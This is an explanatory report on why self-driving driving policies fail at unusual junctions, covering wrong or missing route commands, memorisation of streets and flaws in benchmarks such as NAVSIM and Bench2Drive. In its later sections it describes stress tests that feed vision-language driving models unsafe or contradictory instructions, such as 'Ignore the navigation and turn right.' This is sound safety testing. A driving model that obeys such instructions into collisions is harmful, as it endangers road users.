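# How self-driving cars fail at unusual junctions, and when a stop counts as unsafe

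## How a self-driving car handles a junction, and what makes a layout unusual

A self-driving car, in the strict sense, is a car with an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions, with no human supervising. Robotaxis are the best-known example. The conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, make up the system's operational design domain. The system's driving policy turns what the car senses into a planned path and speed. Engineers train a "learned" policy from data instead of writing out its rules, and it can fail where the road differs from what it has learned.

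Between junctions, a car follows its lane and has few decisions to make. At a junction, the lane markings often stop, there are several exits, and the paths of different road users cross in a shared area called the conflict area. A car that fails there gets in other road users' way.

### One left turn

Suppose a robotaxi has to turn left across oncoming traffic at a four-way junction with traffic lights. It first has to sense its surroundings. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, lidar (a laser scanner) measures the shape of the scene, cameras read signs and the colour of the lights, and radar tracks speeds and works through rain and fog.

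The later steps are easier to follow in an older research system whose designers published the details. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a system from Waymo's research arm in which perception software redraws the scene as a stack of top-down pictures. Separate pictures show the lanes, kerbs and stop signs, the recent state of the traffic lights, the speed limits, and the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians as boxes. A network then predicts where each box will be over the coming moments, which for a left turn mostly means predicting the movement of oncoming cars. A second network plans the car's own path one position at a time, with a heading and a speed at each point. Finally, a controller converts the path into steering and braking that the vehicle can physically carry out, and the whole process repeats with an updated picture of the scene.

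The pictures of lanes and traffic don't show which way the passenger wants to go, so the policy also needs a route command, the instruction from navigation that specifies which exit to take. In ChauffeurNet, the intended route is drawn on one more picture in the input stack, so the prediction network and the planning network both use it. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that learned policies need this command because the same view of a junction can call for going straight, turning left or turning right, and a network that only copies drivers has no way to choose.

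The command can take other forms. EMMA, a later Waymo research model, gets it from navigation software as text such as "turn left", according to Vanhoucke's slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*. Other models get a target point, a spot on the route ahead. Bench2Drive, a widely used simulator benchmark, can supply both an instruction and a target point. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bench2Drive route as a line of points about a metre apart, each with an instruction attached. At every step, the test software sends one point and its instruction. So where "turn left" begins on the approach depends on how the software is set to move along that line.

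The words "left", "right" and "straight" are also coarse. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) labels an exit "left" if its heading is more than 30° to the left of the current lane's, "right" if it is more than 30° to the right, and "straight" otherwise. This works at an ordinary crossroads, but if a junction has two exits on the left, one at 45° and another at 100°, both are labelled "left".

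### Separate modules or one network

A chain of modules, each with its own job, handled the left turn above. *Evaluating Robustness over High Level Driving Instruction for Autonomous Driving* (Carton, Filliat and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual argument for this design, which is that engineers can train each module separately, making the car's behaviour easier to control and interpret. The usual argument against it is that modules tuned separately may not produce good driving together. For instance, a perception module can score well at detecting objects while losing details that the planner needs.

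An end-to-end model is a single network that turns sensor input into a planned path, and training adjusts the whole network to improve the final driving. The cause of a failure is harder to find than in a modular system, because there may be no obvious module at fault. Carton and colleagues also point out that a car should give what it detects on the road priority over navigation instructions, which matters a lot at junctions. This priority comes naturally in a modular system, but nobody specifies it in an end-to-end model, so testing is the only way to find out whether the network follows it.

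Real systems often fall between the modular and end-to-end extremes. Guan and colleagues note that many "end-to-end" models keep recognisable internal parts, such as an overhead map of the scene. Waymo rejects both extremes. Its fullest public account of its software, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes two networks. One fuses sensor data for fast reactions, while the other is slower and handles images and text, for unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other traffic will do and proposes paths, and a separate layer checks each path.

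Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though he has a commercial interest in that argument. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that Waymo's image-and-text network resembles what Tesla and Wayve say about their own systems, and that the sensor-fusing network makes Waymo's system a hybrid.

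### How a policy learns

In imitation learning, a network is trained on recorded situations until the path it plans matches what the human driver did. Most research uses this method because recordings are plentiful, but a large dataset is not enough. Bansal and colleagues had 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, and their network did not have to handle perception or control. When trained by imitation alone, it would still get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when there was room to edge past. They blamed compounding error, in which small mistakes lead the car into situations that are missing from the recordings because the human driver never got into them. After they added artificially disturbed drives and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, the model could drive a real car.

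Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. At each step the policy observes a state (say, a camera image and the current speed), picks an action (steer, brake) and receives a number, the reward. Training shifts it towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, went through about 100 studies that do this in CARLA, a free driving simulator, which is a sensible place for a policy that learns by trial and error to have its errors. A great deal hangs on the reward. Carton and colleagues used this one:

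reward = 1.0 × (target speed − |target speed − speed|) + 10 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × (15 − |α|)

Here d is the distance from the centre of the road in metres, α is the angle between car and road in degrees, and the target speed is 35 km/h, or 15 km/h at junctions. Taking speeds in km/h, a perfectly placed car crossing a junction at 15 km/h receives a reward of 26.5 per step. The same car standing still in the middle of the junction still receives 11.5. The formula has no term for collisions, so any penalty for a crash must come from elsewhere, such as the reward the car loses if the run ends there.

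### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores the plan a model makes from recorded driving, but the car never carries out that plan. In a closed-loop test, the model drives and must deal with the situations its own actions produce. Open-loop tests are easy to run and need no simulator, but they may reveal little about how well a model handles turns.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, compared planning a turn with driving it. They ran six published end-to-end models through 269 turns from three simulators that rebuild real streets from recorded drives. Four of the six also had a score on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that judges a four-second plan made from a single recorded moment. Under a strict rule, 86 to 95% of those four models' plans for NAVSIM's turns succeeded. When the same four drove the simulators' turns in closed loop, they passed 9 to 68%, depending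 on model and simulator, even though the rule was more lenient. Of the recorded human drives, 88 to 100% passed. Most of these models could follow a straight road well enough.

Open-loop scores are probably useful for comparing two versions of one model, but they are less reliable for comparing rival models. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites Waymo research in which open-loop error tracked closed-loop failures within one family of models as data and computing power grew. The relationship did not hold across different designs.

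Closed-loop scores can also depend on software outside the model. The software that Bench2Drive uses to turn plans into steering sometimes discards the model's steering and aims at the target point instead. In some scenarios, it does this for more than half of all frames. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this off on a ten-route subset and tested two of the field's most-cited models. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's barely changed. They also ran a dummy model that ignored its sensors and drove towards the target point at a constant 5 metres per second. It scored 48.6, within five points of both models' scores under the default settings.

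### Four ways a layout can be unusual

Some junctions have a rare shape, such as a roundabout or a wide crossing with no markings. The policy's training data may include few similar junctions, even when the map is correct and the route command is sensible.

Other junctions are unusual only because the model's training data doesn't cover the place they are in, and a resident would find them ordinary. Researchers usually test how a policy handles such junctions by training it in one simulated town and then driving it in another.

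A temporary change can make a junction unusual even if the map and the training data were both accurate a week earlier. For example, cones may close a lane or a ramp, an officer may direct traffic by hand, or a power cut may turn off the signals. Waymo says it treats its detailed maps as an additional input, which lets the onboard computer deal with changes such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. It also says its image-and-text network helps to interpret an officer's gestures. Waymo's post describes the company's own design and gives no success rates for either capability.

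Finally, the road may be ordinary but the route command may not fit it. Carton and colleagues give the example of navigation that still directs the car into a street closed for roadworks. They also consider a lost GPS signal, which leaves the car with the instruction to follow its lane even though it has reached a crossing.

A junction can be unusual in more than one way. A closed ramp is a temporary change that also makes the command to take that ramp wrong. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a model faced both a rare shape and a bad command. At a roundabout, it received the command "turn right" where the human driver had gone left, and it planned a path against the traffic. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. More recordings of roundabouts should help a model handle roundabouts, but they won't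 add today's roadworks to navigation software that lacks them.

### Four ways it can go wrong

The rest of this report looks at cars that leave the road, hit something, drive on where the road is closed, or stop inside the junction. Published tests cover these failures unevenly. Gao and colleagues count five kinds of failed turn: leaving the drivable area, an at-fault collision, not taking the turn, stalling, and never reaching the junction. They do not count running a red light against a model. Leaving the road ended 38 to 48% of the failed turns, depending on the simulator, while collisions with other vehicles ended about a tenth. Carton and colleagues count collisions, leaving the road and stopping in the middle of the crossing as unsafe. Neither list includes driving into a closed lane, so evidence on that failure has to come mostly from public roads.

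The terms for stopping need the most careful definition. A mid-junction stop means coming to rest inside the conflict area when no traffic or signal requires it. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) turns this into a test rule that the car must not stop inside the junction's "critical zone". CARLA's built-in autopilot broke that rule at a simulated crossing with a yield sign. A stall means stopping and not starting again although the way is open, and it can happen anywhere. Hard braking means slowing faster than a set threshold, with or without a reason, so an emergency stop for a child counts.

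When a self-driving system can no longer drive as intended, it is designed to perform a fallback, which should end in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Before that point, the system may use graceful degradation, giving up speed, comfort or progress step by step while keeping risk low. But a car can need its fallback halfway through a left turn, and then the stop that was supposed to be safe happens in the conflict area.

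### Research models and robotaxis

Most of the published experiments test research models in simulators, and the companies that run robotaxis disclose little about their software. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey where the technical detail was too thin to compare. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, wrote that Waymo's 2025 account revealed "a little more" of the company's approach. That is about right, since the post explains the parts of the approach and how they connect but gives no failure rates for junctions. Waymo writes that it puts a new version on the road only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. A structured argument of that sort, backed by evidence and made for a stated use, is called a safety case.

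Outsiders have not been able to fill the gap. US Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies he questioned in 2026 refused to reveal how often remote staff help their cars. Kelley (2025), in *Why companies don't share AV crash data*, attributes companies' general silence mostly to a lack of incentive. Independent investigations are few. As of April 2026, the US accident investigator NTSB listed two completed cases and two open ones in its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, and none of the four entries describes a car that failed because of a junction's layout.

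Simulator tests and reports from public roads therefore need to be read separately. The six models that Gao and colleagues tested passed 36% of their turns on average, but a similar rate shouldn't be expected of a robotaxi, which may have detailed maps, a separate layer checking its paths and remote staff to call on. Even among research models, results from one simulator are a poor guide to results in another. Models with a "home" simulator, one their authors had trained or reported on, passed 64% of turns there and 36% on the other two. In a simulator, an experimenter can run the same turn eight times with slightly different starts and see what changes the outcome. A report from a public road shows that a real car did something, but usually lacks the data needed to explain why.

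## When the route command does not fit the junction

In 2021, Carton and colleagues tested what a learned driving policy does when the route command is for an exit that doesn't exist. They knew of no earlier test of this kind. In the usual benchmarks, the route commands were always correct.

The test took place in one town in the CARLA simulator, in clear midday weather with no other traffic. It used three types of crossing, each missing one exit: right, left, or straight ahead. There were ten crossings of each type, and every policy drove each crossing twice, starting just before it, for a total of 60 runs per policy. In one run, the command was to take the missing exit. In the other, the policy kept receiving "follow lane", the default command between junctions, as it would if the navigation system had failed to detect the crossing.

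A run counted as unsafe if the car hit something, left the road or stopped in the middle of the junction. Stopping there counted because the standard was a human driver, who could respond to an impossible instruction by stopping before the junction or taking any exit that exists.

Two of the five policies came from other teams and were among the best of their time. Learning by Cheating is an imitation learner. Its designers first trained a network that was given the layout of the town, then used it to train a second network that received only camera images. MaRLn, from a team at the car-parts supplier Valeo, uses reinforcement learning on top of a separately trained perception network. Carton and colleagues trained the other three themselves, also with reinforcement learning. One received a perfect segmentation of the scene, which is an image with every pixel labelled as road, lane marking,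 pavement and so on. Another received ordinary camera images. The third also received camera images and was trained to produce a segmentation from them as an extra ("auxiliary") task.

Each crossing column in the table gives two counts of unsafe runs out of ten, the first when the command named the missing exit and the second when it was "follow lane". The ordinary benchmark column gives the lowest and highest success rates across familiar and new towns and weather, for drives with correct commands and no traffic.

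| Policy | Ordinary benchmark | No right exit | No left exit | No road ahead | Unsafe, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | 98–100% | 0 + 0 | 5 + 0 | 10 + 8 | 23 |
| MaRLn | 98–100% | 2 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 10 + 0 | 13 |
| Segmentation input | 100% | 0 + 0 | 10 + 6 | 9 + 10 | 35 |
| Camera input | 40–98% | 0 + 0 | 1 + 4 | 7 + 4 | 16 |
| Camera input, auxiliary task | 68–92% | 0 + 1 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 3 |

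The policy with a perfect score on the ordinary benchmark did worst when given wrong commands, and the policy that handled wrong commands best was mediocre when the commands were right. The ordinary benchmark scores could not have predicted this.

Crossings with no road ahead accounted for 58 of the 90 unsafe runs. There, Learning by Cheating mostly kept going straight, even towards a wall, and usually hit whatever was in front of it. The policy with the auxiliary task turned left or right and had no failures. Crossings with no right exit caused almost no problems, probably because the unbroken pavement on the car's right guided it.

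### Command branches, and why one policy coped

All three of the team's own policies use command branches, which are copies of the last part of the network, one for each command. The route command selects which copy drives the car. Designers like this arrangement because the network follows the command more reliably than when the command is just another input.

It also suggests how a wrong command can make a car drive so badly. If commands are always correct during training, the "turn left" branch is trained only where a left turn exists, and the "follow lane" branch is never trained on driving through a crossing. A wrong command then puts the car under the control of a branch that wasn't trained on that kind of scene. But branches can't be the whole explanation, since the policy with 3 unsafe runs and the policy with 35 both had them.

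Carton and colleagues think the policies behaved differently because they had learned to rely on different cues. Road markings stop inside CARLA's junctions, so the policy with segmentation input would begin its turn in the commanded direction and then line itself up with the markings of the road it was joining. Its segmentation was always perfect, so it never needed any other cue. When the road didn't exist, it had no markings to correct its course with. The camera policies had trained on images with heavy rain, blur and missing patches, where markings were often invisible, so they had to use other cues such as the pavement.

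On this account, the auxiliary segmentation task also helps. Most of the image-processing layers serve both driving and segmentation, so training connects the labelled parts of the scene with the reward. The policy can then prioritise what is visible over the command. The authors also suspect that MaRLn lost robustness because its perception network stayed frozen while it learned to drive.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two camera policies differed in more than the auxiliary task. The plain one started from a network already trained on segmentation, while the other started from scratch. The paper proposes a cleaner test of the road-marking idea, randomly hiding parts of the segmentation during training, but leaves it for future work.

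### Counting the stops differently

MaRLn's result depends heavily on treating a mid-junction stop as unsafe. Ten of its 13 unsafe runs came when the command was "go straight" and there was no road ahead. Carton and colleagues write that it rarely collided in that situation and mostly stopped in the middle of the crossing. If all ten were stops and stops were acceptable, its count would fall from 13 to 3, level with the best policy. They didn't publish a separate count of stops, so the actual fall could be smaller. "Rarely" suggests that at least one of the ten was a collision.

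The same recount would reduce the failures of Learning by Cheating much less. Its five failures at crossings with no left exit were abrupt stops, and not counting them would lower its total from 23 to 18. In most of the remaining failures, the car drove straight on where there was no road.

The benchmark gives solid evidence that good policies could fail when the command was wrong, but the ranking depends on a judgement about how unsafe it is to stop. The simulation had no other traffic that could hit a stopped car, so the runs don't measure how dangerous those stops would have been.

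### Newer models that barely use the command

Models tested in 2025 and 2026 still have this weakness, but it now takes two forms. Some models follow a bad command into trouble, while others hardly react to commands at all. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that ignores every instruction looks safe when the instructions are bad, and that one that follows every instruction looks good when they are sensible. A test with wrong commands therefore shows little unless testers also check that the model can follow correct ones.

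Transfuser, a widely used end-to-end model, scores about the same on the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM whether or not its route commands are correct. With correct commands it scores 84.0 out of 100. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports scores of 84.7 with random commands, 84.4 with no command, and 84.3 with a constant "left". At one open junction where the human driver had turned right, the model carried out neither "go forward" nor "turn left".

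One reason is that a model can often predict the turn from its other inputs. Gao and colleagues found that the car's motion just before a turn already indicates the turn in 78% of cases in NAVSIM's training data. When they told one recent model, WA-JEPA, to go straight in 300 recorded turns, its plan still followed the turn in 279 of them. Swapping "left" and "right" at T-junctions moved WA-JEPA's plan by less than 1°, but it moved the plans of two other models, UniAD and AutoVLA, by about 80°.

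The commands in the training data can also be wrong. The command is usually inferred afterwards from the path the human driver took. A car going straight on at a roundabout swings sideways, so it can be labelled "turn left". A driver who changes lanes early for a distant turn is labelled "go forward". A model trained on such examples may learn to give the command less weight.

*Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* measures how often models fail to follow a sensible command, using all 3,531 commands that the road layout allowed at 1,512 recorded junctions. Hydra-MDP, a model that scores thousands of candidate paths and picks the best, did not follow over 30% of them. About 43% of the commands were the ones the human driver had followed, which should be easier for the model, so the failure rate for the alternatives alone is probably higher.

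Closed-loop results look worse still. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and written instructions and output a path. It ran each model twice in the same simulated scene with opposite instructions, both feasible, such as turning left and going straight. Across six models, 93.2% of the successful runs were paired with a failure on the opposite instruction. LMDrive had the highest success rate on single instructions, 12%, but never completed both runs in a pair. Many of the tasks, such as parking in a named space, were harder than a junction turn, so these rates reflect how well the models follow instructions in general more than how they handle junctions.

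### Newer models that follow a bad command

Xie and colleagues ran the closest recent equivalent to the 2021 test. They took 300 recorded scenes from NAVSIM and replaced the command with a left or right turn that would cause a collision or take the car off the drivable area if carried out. Some scenes were junctions and others were lane changes. AutoVLA's score dropped from 88.2 to 70.7, and about a fifth of its plans left the drivable area. Three other models lost between 6 and 10 points, two of them mainly because they made less progress, which is a much better way to fail. This was an open-loop test, so it can't show whether the cars would have corrected themselves a second later.

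A second test by the same team does let the car drive. On 150 routes in CARLA, the model received an unsafe written instruction, such as to hold its lane and speed with an obstacle ahead, just as something dangerous happened. SimLingo, a leading model on ordinary routes, completed 37% of these routes and had 66 collisions by default. Collisions rose to 166 with a tag telling it to prioritise instructions, and fell only slightly, to 60, with a safety tag.

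*ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested two models with instructions that contradict the route, such as "Ignore the navigation and turn right." On short CARLA routes, both models' driving scores fell by nearly half, from about 70 to about 37. The score multiplies how much of the original route the car completes by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, so a car that obeys the false instruction and drives well down the wrong street loses most of its score. Infractions changed much less than route completion did.

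The results are harder to trust on longer routes. With misleading instructions, LMDrive lost 4.4 points and BEVDriver lost 14. But LMDrive gained 9.4 points when the instructions only contained typing errors. Typing errors presumably don't improve driving, so LMDrive's 4.4-point drop may well be noise.

You et al. also included six cases where the right response was to refuse an unsafe or impossible request, or to do something safe instead. The six models tested had three successes in total, all refusals, and failed all 24 attempts at a safe alternative. LMDrive stayed safe in five of its six cases but gave the intended safe refusal in only two. Six cases is a tiny sample, but the results fit the broader pattern that avoiding a dangerous action is easier than finding a useful one to replace it.

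None of these three teams reported mid-junction stops as a separate category, so their results don't show whether a current model, told to take an exit that doesn't exist, would stop in the conflict area as MaRLn did.

### Late and missing commands

There is little evidence so far that late commands cause failed turns. Gao and colleagues retested two models on turns they had failed, this time giving the command earlier, 40 metres before the junction. One model completed 2 of its 20 turns, and the other completed none of its 19.

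A missing route has clearer effects. The same team tested a model called garage with its route, and an earlier version that had been trained without one. The version without a route had a pass rate on turns 7 to 29 percentage points lower, depending on the simulator, mainly because it chose the wrong exit by going straight on or turning the wrong way. It left the road less often than the version with a route, although in one simulator it also reached far fewer junctions. This is a milder test than losing a GPS signal, because the model had learned to drive without a route from the start.

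Vague instructions are a partial version of the same problem. When Hamid and colleagues changed "make a left turn" to "make a turn up ahead", BEVDriver's route completion on short routes fell from 81% to 62%, while its infraction score improved from 0.87 to 0.97 out of 1. A car that ends its route early has fewer chances to break a rule, so the infraction score alone would make vague instructions seem safer.

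### Training on commands the driver never received

Most of these failures happen because recorded drives don't show the model what to do with a command that the scene rules out. Each recorded drive contains one scene, one command and one outcome. As *Cartender* (2026) points out, a policy that ignores the command therefore fits the recordings as well as one that obeys it regardless of the scene. *Cartender* uses a vision-language model to propose other things the driver could have done at each moment, along with the command that would go with each. Commands the scene can't support become negative examples.

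Adding only the feasible alternatives to the training data helps a model follow commands. In the *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* test, it raised the share of commands Transfuser followed from 67.5% to 81.5%. Transfuser's driving score on the same junctions fell from 83.4 to 72.6, which the researchers attribute to turns being harder to drive than straight roads. This training doesn't teach a model to refuse commands, because the road allows every command in the data.

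Xie and colleagues built a model that can override the route command. In a modular system, a rule-based planner checks the command against the traffic lights and pedestrians before acting on it. An end-to-end model has no such step, so their model, also called SafeDriveVLA, selects one of three modes before it plans a path: follow the command at once, follow it cautiously, or override it. They inferred the correct mode for each training example from the expert driver's actions.

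On their unsafe-instruction routes, this step cut traffic violations from 47 to 10 but collisions only from 46 to 40. In a separate test with no traffic and every light green, the model's rate of following safe instructions rose only from 55% to 60%. The team then added a second network that predicts how the scene would develop if the car followed the instruction exactly. The rate of following safe instructions rose to 83%, and collisions stayed about the same, at 38. Increasing the training data alone, from a fifth of the dataset to all of it, had made the basic model safer under bad instructions but worse at following good ones.

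That is the most promising result so far, though it comes from a benchmark the same team built, with instructions drawn from a fixed pool of phrasings. The model chose the expected mode in 90% of frames it had not trained on, but in only 77% for left turns, because it is hard to tell following an instruction at once from following it cautiously when the car has to cross oncoming traffic.

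## Places and road shapes the model has not seen

A car can receive the right route command and still fail because its driving policy was never trained on a junction like the one ahead. A policy that has learned to handle crossroads in general should manage an ordinary crossroads in an unfamiliar city, but a policy that has learned only particular crossroads will do well where its training data was collected and worse elsewhere. An ordinary benchmark may not reveal which kind of policy a car has.

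### Planning from memory

An imitation learner is trained to match the recorded path, regardless of which cues it uses. If several recorded drives cross the same junction, the network can learn to associate the look of the place, such as a row of shopfronts, with the path those drives took. It can then produce that path from a new picture of the junction without working out where the road goes. It would still score well in a test at the same junction on a different day.

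In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how well a planner can drive using stored knowledge of a place. They replaced the camera input of DrivoR, one of the best end-to-end models on NAVSIM, with stored image features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the car. The planner also received the car's current speed, acceleration and route command. The stored features could give it the road layout, but not the current traffic or the colour of the lights. With stored features, the planner scored 91.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither.

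NAVSIM's format helped the model, because each test lasts only four seconds and often starts with the car already moving. If the recorded driver had begun to brake for a red light, the car's deceleration was a strong hint to keep braking. In Bench2Drive, where routes are longer and the car starts from a standstill, the same swap cut the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7.

Löwens and colleagues deliberately built this memory as a separate store. If an ordinary end-to-end model memorizes places, it has to store them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have to test the model in places absent from its training data to find out whether it has memorized any.

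### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM's main score, PDMS, takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used the same scoring function to choose between possible paths. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, define it for a single scene as:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

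- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Some collisions don't count, for instance when the car is standing still.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP (ego progress) is how far the car gets along its route, as a share of how far the rule-based planner estimates it could safely have gone.
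- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would soon hit something by holding its speed and heading.
- C (comfort) compares the car's acceleration, and how abruptly that acceleration changes, with fixed limits.

A car that drives smoothly and safely but covers only 80% of the possible distance scores 92. If it also gets too close to another vehicle, it scores 50, and if it leaves the drivable area, it scores 0. A car that stands still for all four seconds when it could have driven on can score 58, because it loses only the progress term.

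The benchmark averages these scores over all scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against recalculating the final score from the averages of the separate terms. Suppose a car drives one scene perfectly but hits someone and leaves the road in another. Its average score is 50, but NC and DAC each average 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives at most 25.

Human drivers score 94.8 on the test scenes. A car that holds its speed and heading scores only about 21, because Dauner and colleagues removed the scenes where that was enough to score well. The score doesn't measure whether the car obeys traffic lights or stop signs, and the other traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the car does.

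### Testing on streets the model has not driven

NAVSIM's usual test can't distinguish driving skill from memory of the streets, because its training and test scenes come from the same streets in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Its new split assigns whole districts of each city to either training or testing, which cuts the overlap to 0.2%. Both sets still contain roundabouts, drop-off zones and large intersections, so the new split tests models on unfamiliar places much more than on unfamiliar road shapes.

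They trained four models twice, once on the usual split and once on the geographic split, and compared the two versions of each model on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The usual split's training data often included another recording of the same place, while the geographic split's did not. Testing each version on its own split's test set would have hidden much of the effect, because the two test sets contain different mixes of scenes. Latent TransFuser would have seemed to lose 0.3 points instead of 3.8.

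DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while DrivoR and Latent TransFuser, a variant of Transfuser, use only cameras. Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion as input, so it can't recognise a place. In the table, a complete failure is a scene that scores 0. A visited place is one where a training drive from the usual split passed within 5 metres in the same direction.

| Model | Score, usual split | Score, geographic split | Complete failures, usual → geographic | Points lost at visited places | Points lost elsewhere |
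|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% → 10.6% | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% → 15.1% | 5.0 | −2.8 (a gain) |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% → 5.5% | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% → 30.1% | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The three models with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points overall. Ego-MLP lost 1.5 points, which is roughly how much of their loss comes from the change in training data alone.

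The last two columns are the strongest evidence for memorisation. Models trained on the geographic split lost points almost entirely at places that the usual-split versions had visited. If the geographic split had only made the training data worse, they should have lost points everywhere. Latent TransFuser's gain at places its usual-split version had not visited comes from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore. On scenes that only the usual-split version of DiffusionDrive had trained on, the gap was about 7 points, so having seen the place helped about as much as having seen the exact scene.

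Most of the drop in scores came from scenes that scored 0. Among the other scenes, no model's average fell by more than 1.4 points. Nearly half of DiffusionDrive's drop came from leaving the road by half a metre or more, which is a serious error. About half of DrivoR's came from leaving it by less than that, where a small difference in driving can cause a large difference in score. On one narrow Pittsburgh street, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser planned a path a few decimetres further left after training on the geographic split, and their scores fell from 98 to 0.

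The four models ranked in the same order, but the gaps between their scores changed. DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3 points, while DiffusionDrive's lead over Latent TransFuser shrank from 6.4 to 4.2. A small lead on the usual benchmark could therefore come from having memorized more about the test streets.

### An unmarked crossing in Boston

One of the Boston scenes is a wide intersection with no lane markings to guide the models. The training drives in the usual split all take one path across it. When trained on that split, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser both follow that path and score 90. The geographic split has no training drives from there to copy. When trained on it, Latent TransFuser turns right, leaves the drivable area and scores 0, while DiffusionDrive drifts left but stays on the road and scores 84.

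The usual-split versions seem to drive better here, but Poh and colleagues note that neither allows for any other route. If roadworks blocked the usual path, a model that had memorised it might still plan to take it. Their experiment doesn't test this. Having memorised the streets is useful for a robotaxi that works the same ones every day, but it becomes a problem when the service moves to a new city or a street changes. A benchmark score that partly reflects memory is a poor guide to how the model will drive in either case.

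Poh and colleagues also show a left turn in Pittsburgh where both models, with and without memory, planned a path that cut the corner and hit a queued vehicle. These plans are open-loop, so the turn might have gone differently in closed loop.

### Maps of roads the cameras cannot see

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also draw an overhead map of their surroundings as an extra training task. About 65% of the mapped area is outside the cameras' view or hidden behind something. Both models take input only from the current moment, so they can't use earlier views to fill in those parts.

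Poh and colleagues scored the maps by dividing the area where the predicted and true roads overlap by the total area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1. DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 for visible road and 0.65 for hidden road when trained on the usual split, and 0.54 and 0.48 when trained on the geographic split. The 0.48 probably reflects guesses, since roads tend to continue and a model can guess part of what is hidden. Such guesses don't explain why the model trained on the usual split did almost as well on hidden road as on visible road, or why it drew hidden lane centre lines slightly better than visible ones.

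The models trained on the usual split also reproduced mistakes in the map data. In one scene, the reference map lacks some drivable areas that the cameras show. The usual-split models left those areas out too, while the models trained on the geographic split drew them.

Models seem to memorise places simply by learning to drive there. The map task was not the cause. When Poh and colleagues removed it and retrained the models, DiffusionDrive's gap between the two splits barely changed, at 5.5 points, and Latent TransFuser's widened from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which has no map task, also lost points.

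Results on another dataset, nuScenes, show a similar pattern. When a model called SparseDrive was tested in places that were not in its training data, its mapping accuracy fell by 59% and its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. However, some models drove well in the NAVSIM scenes despite poor maps.

### The disagreement over Pittsburgh

Löwens and colleagues had already reached a different conclusion, that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main reason for high benchmark scores. They removed every Pittsburgh scene from DrivoR's training data and tested the model only in Pittsburgh, where its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they did the same with two towns in Bench2Drive, the driving score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2.

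The Pittsburgh test used NAVSIM's second version, which has a stricter score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* explains that this score adds penalties for driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights, includes lane keeping, and does not penalize a violation that the human driver also committed. The second version also tests each model twice, first scoring a plan from the recorded position, then more plans from computer-generated views of positions the car might have reached.

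Poh and colleagues reply that those generated views lie off the recorded path, while a model on the recorded path can benefit from having seen that exact place before. They repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with only recorded scenes. Without Pittsburgh in their training data, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser scored 10.8 and 10.6 points lower there, and Ego-MLP scored 3.3 points lower. In the other cities, the first two models scored less than a point lower.

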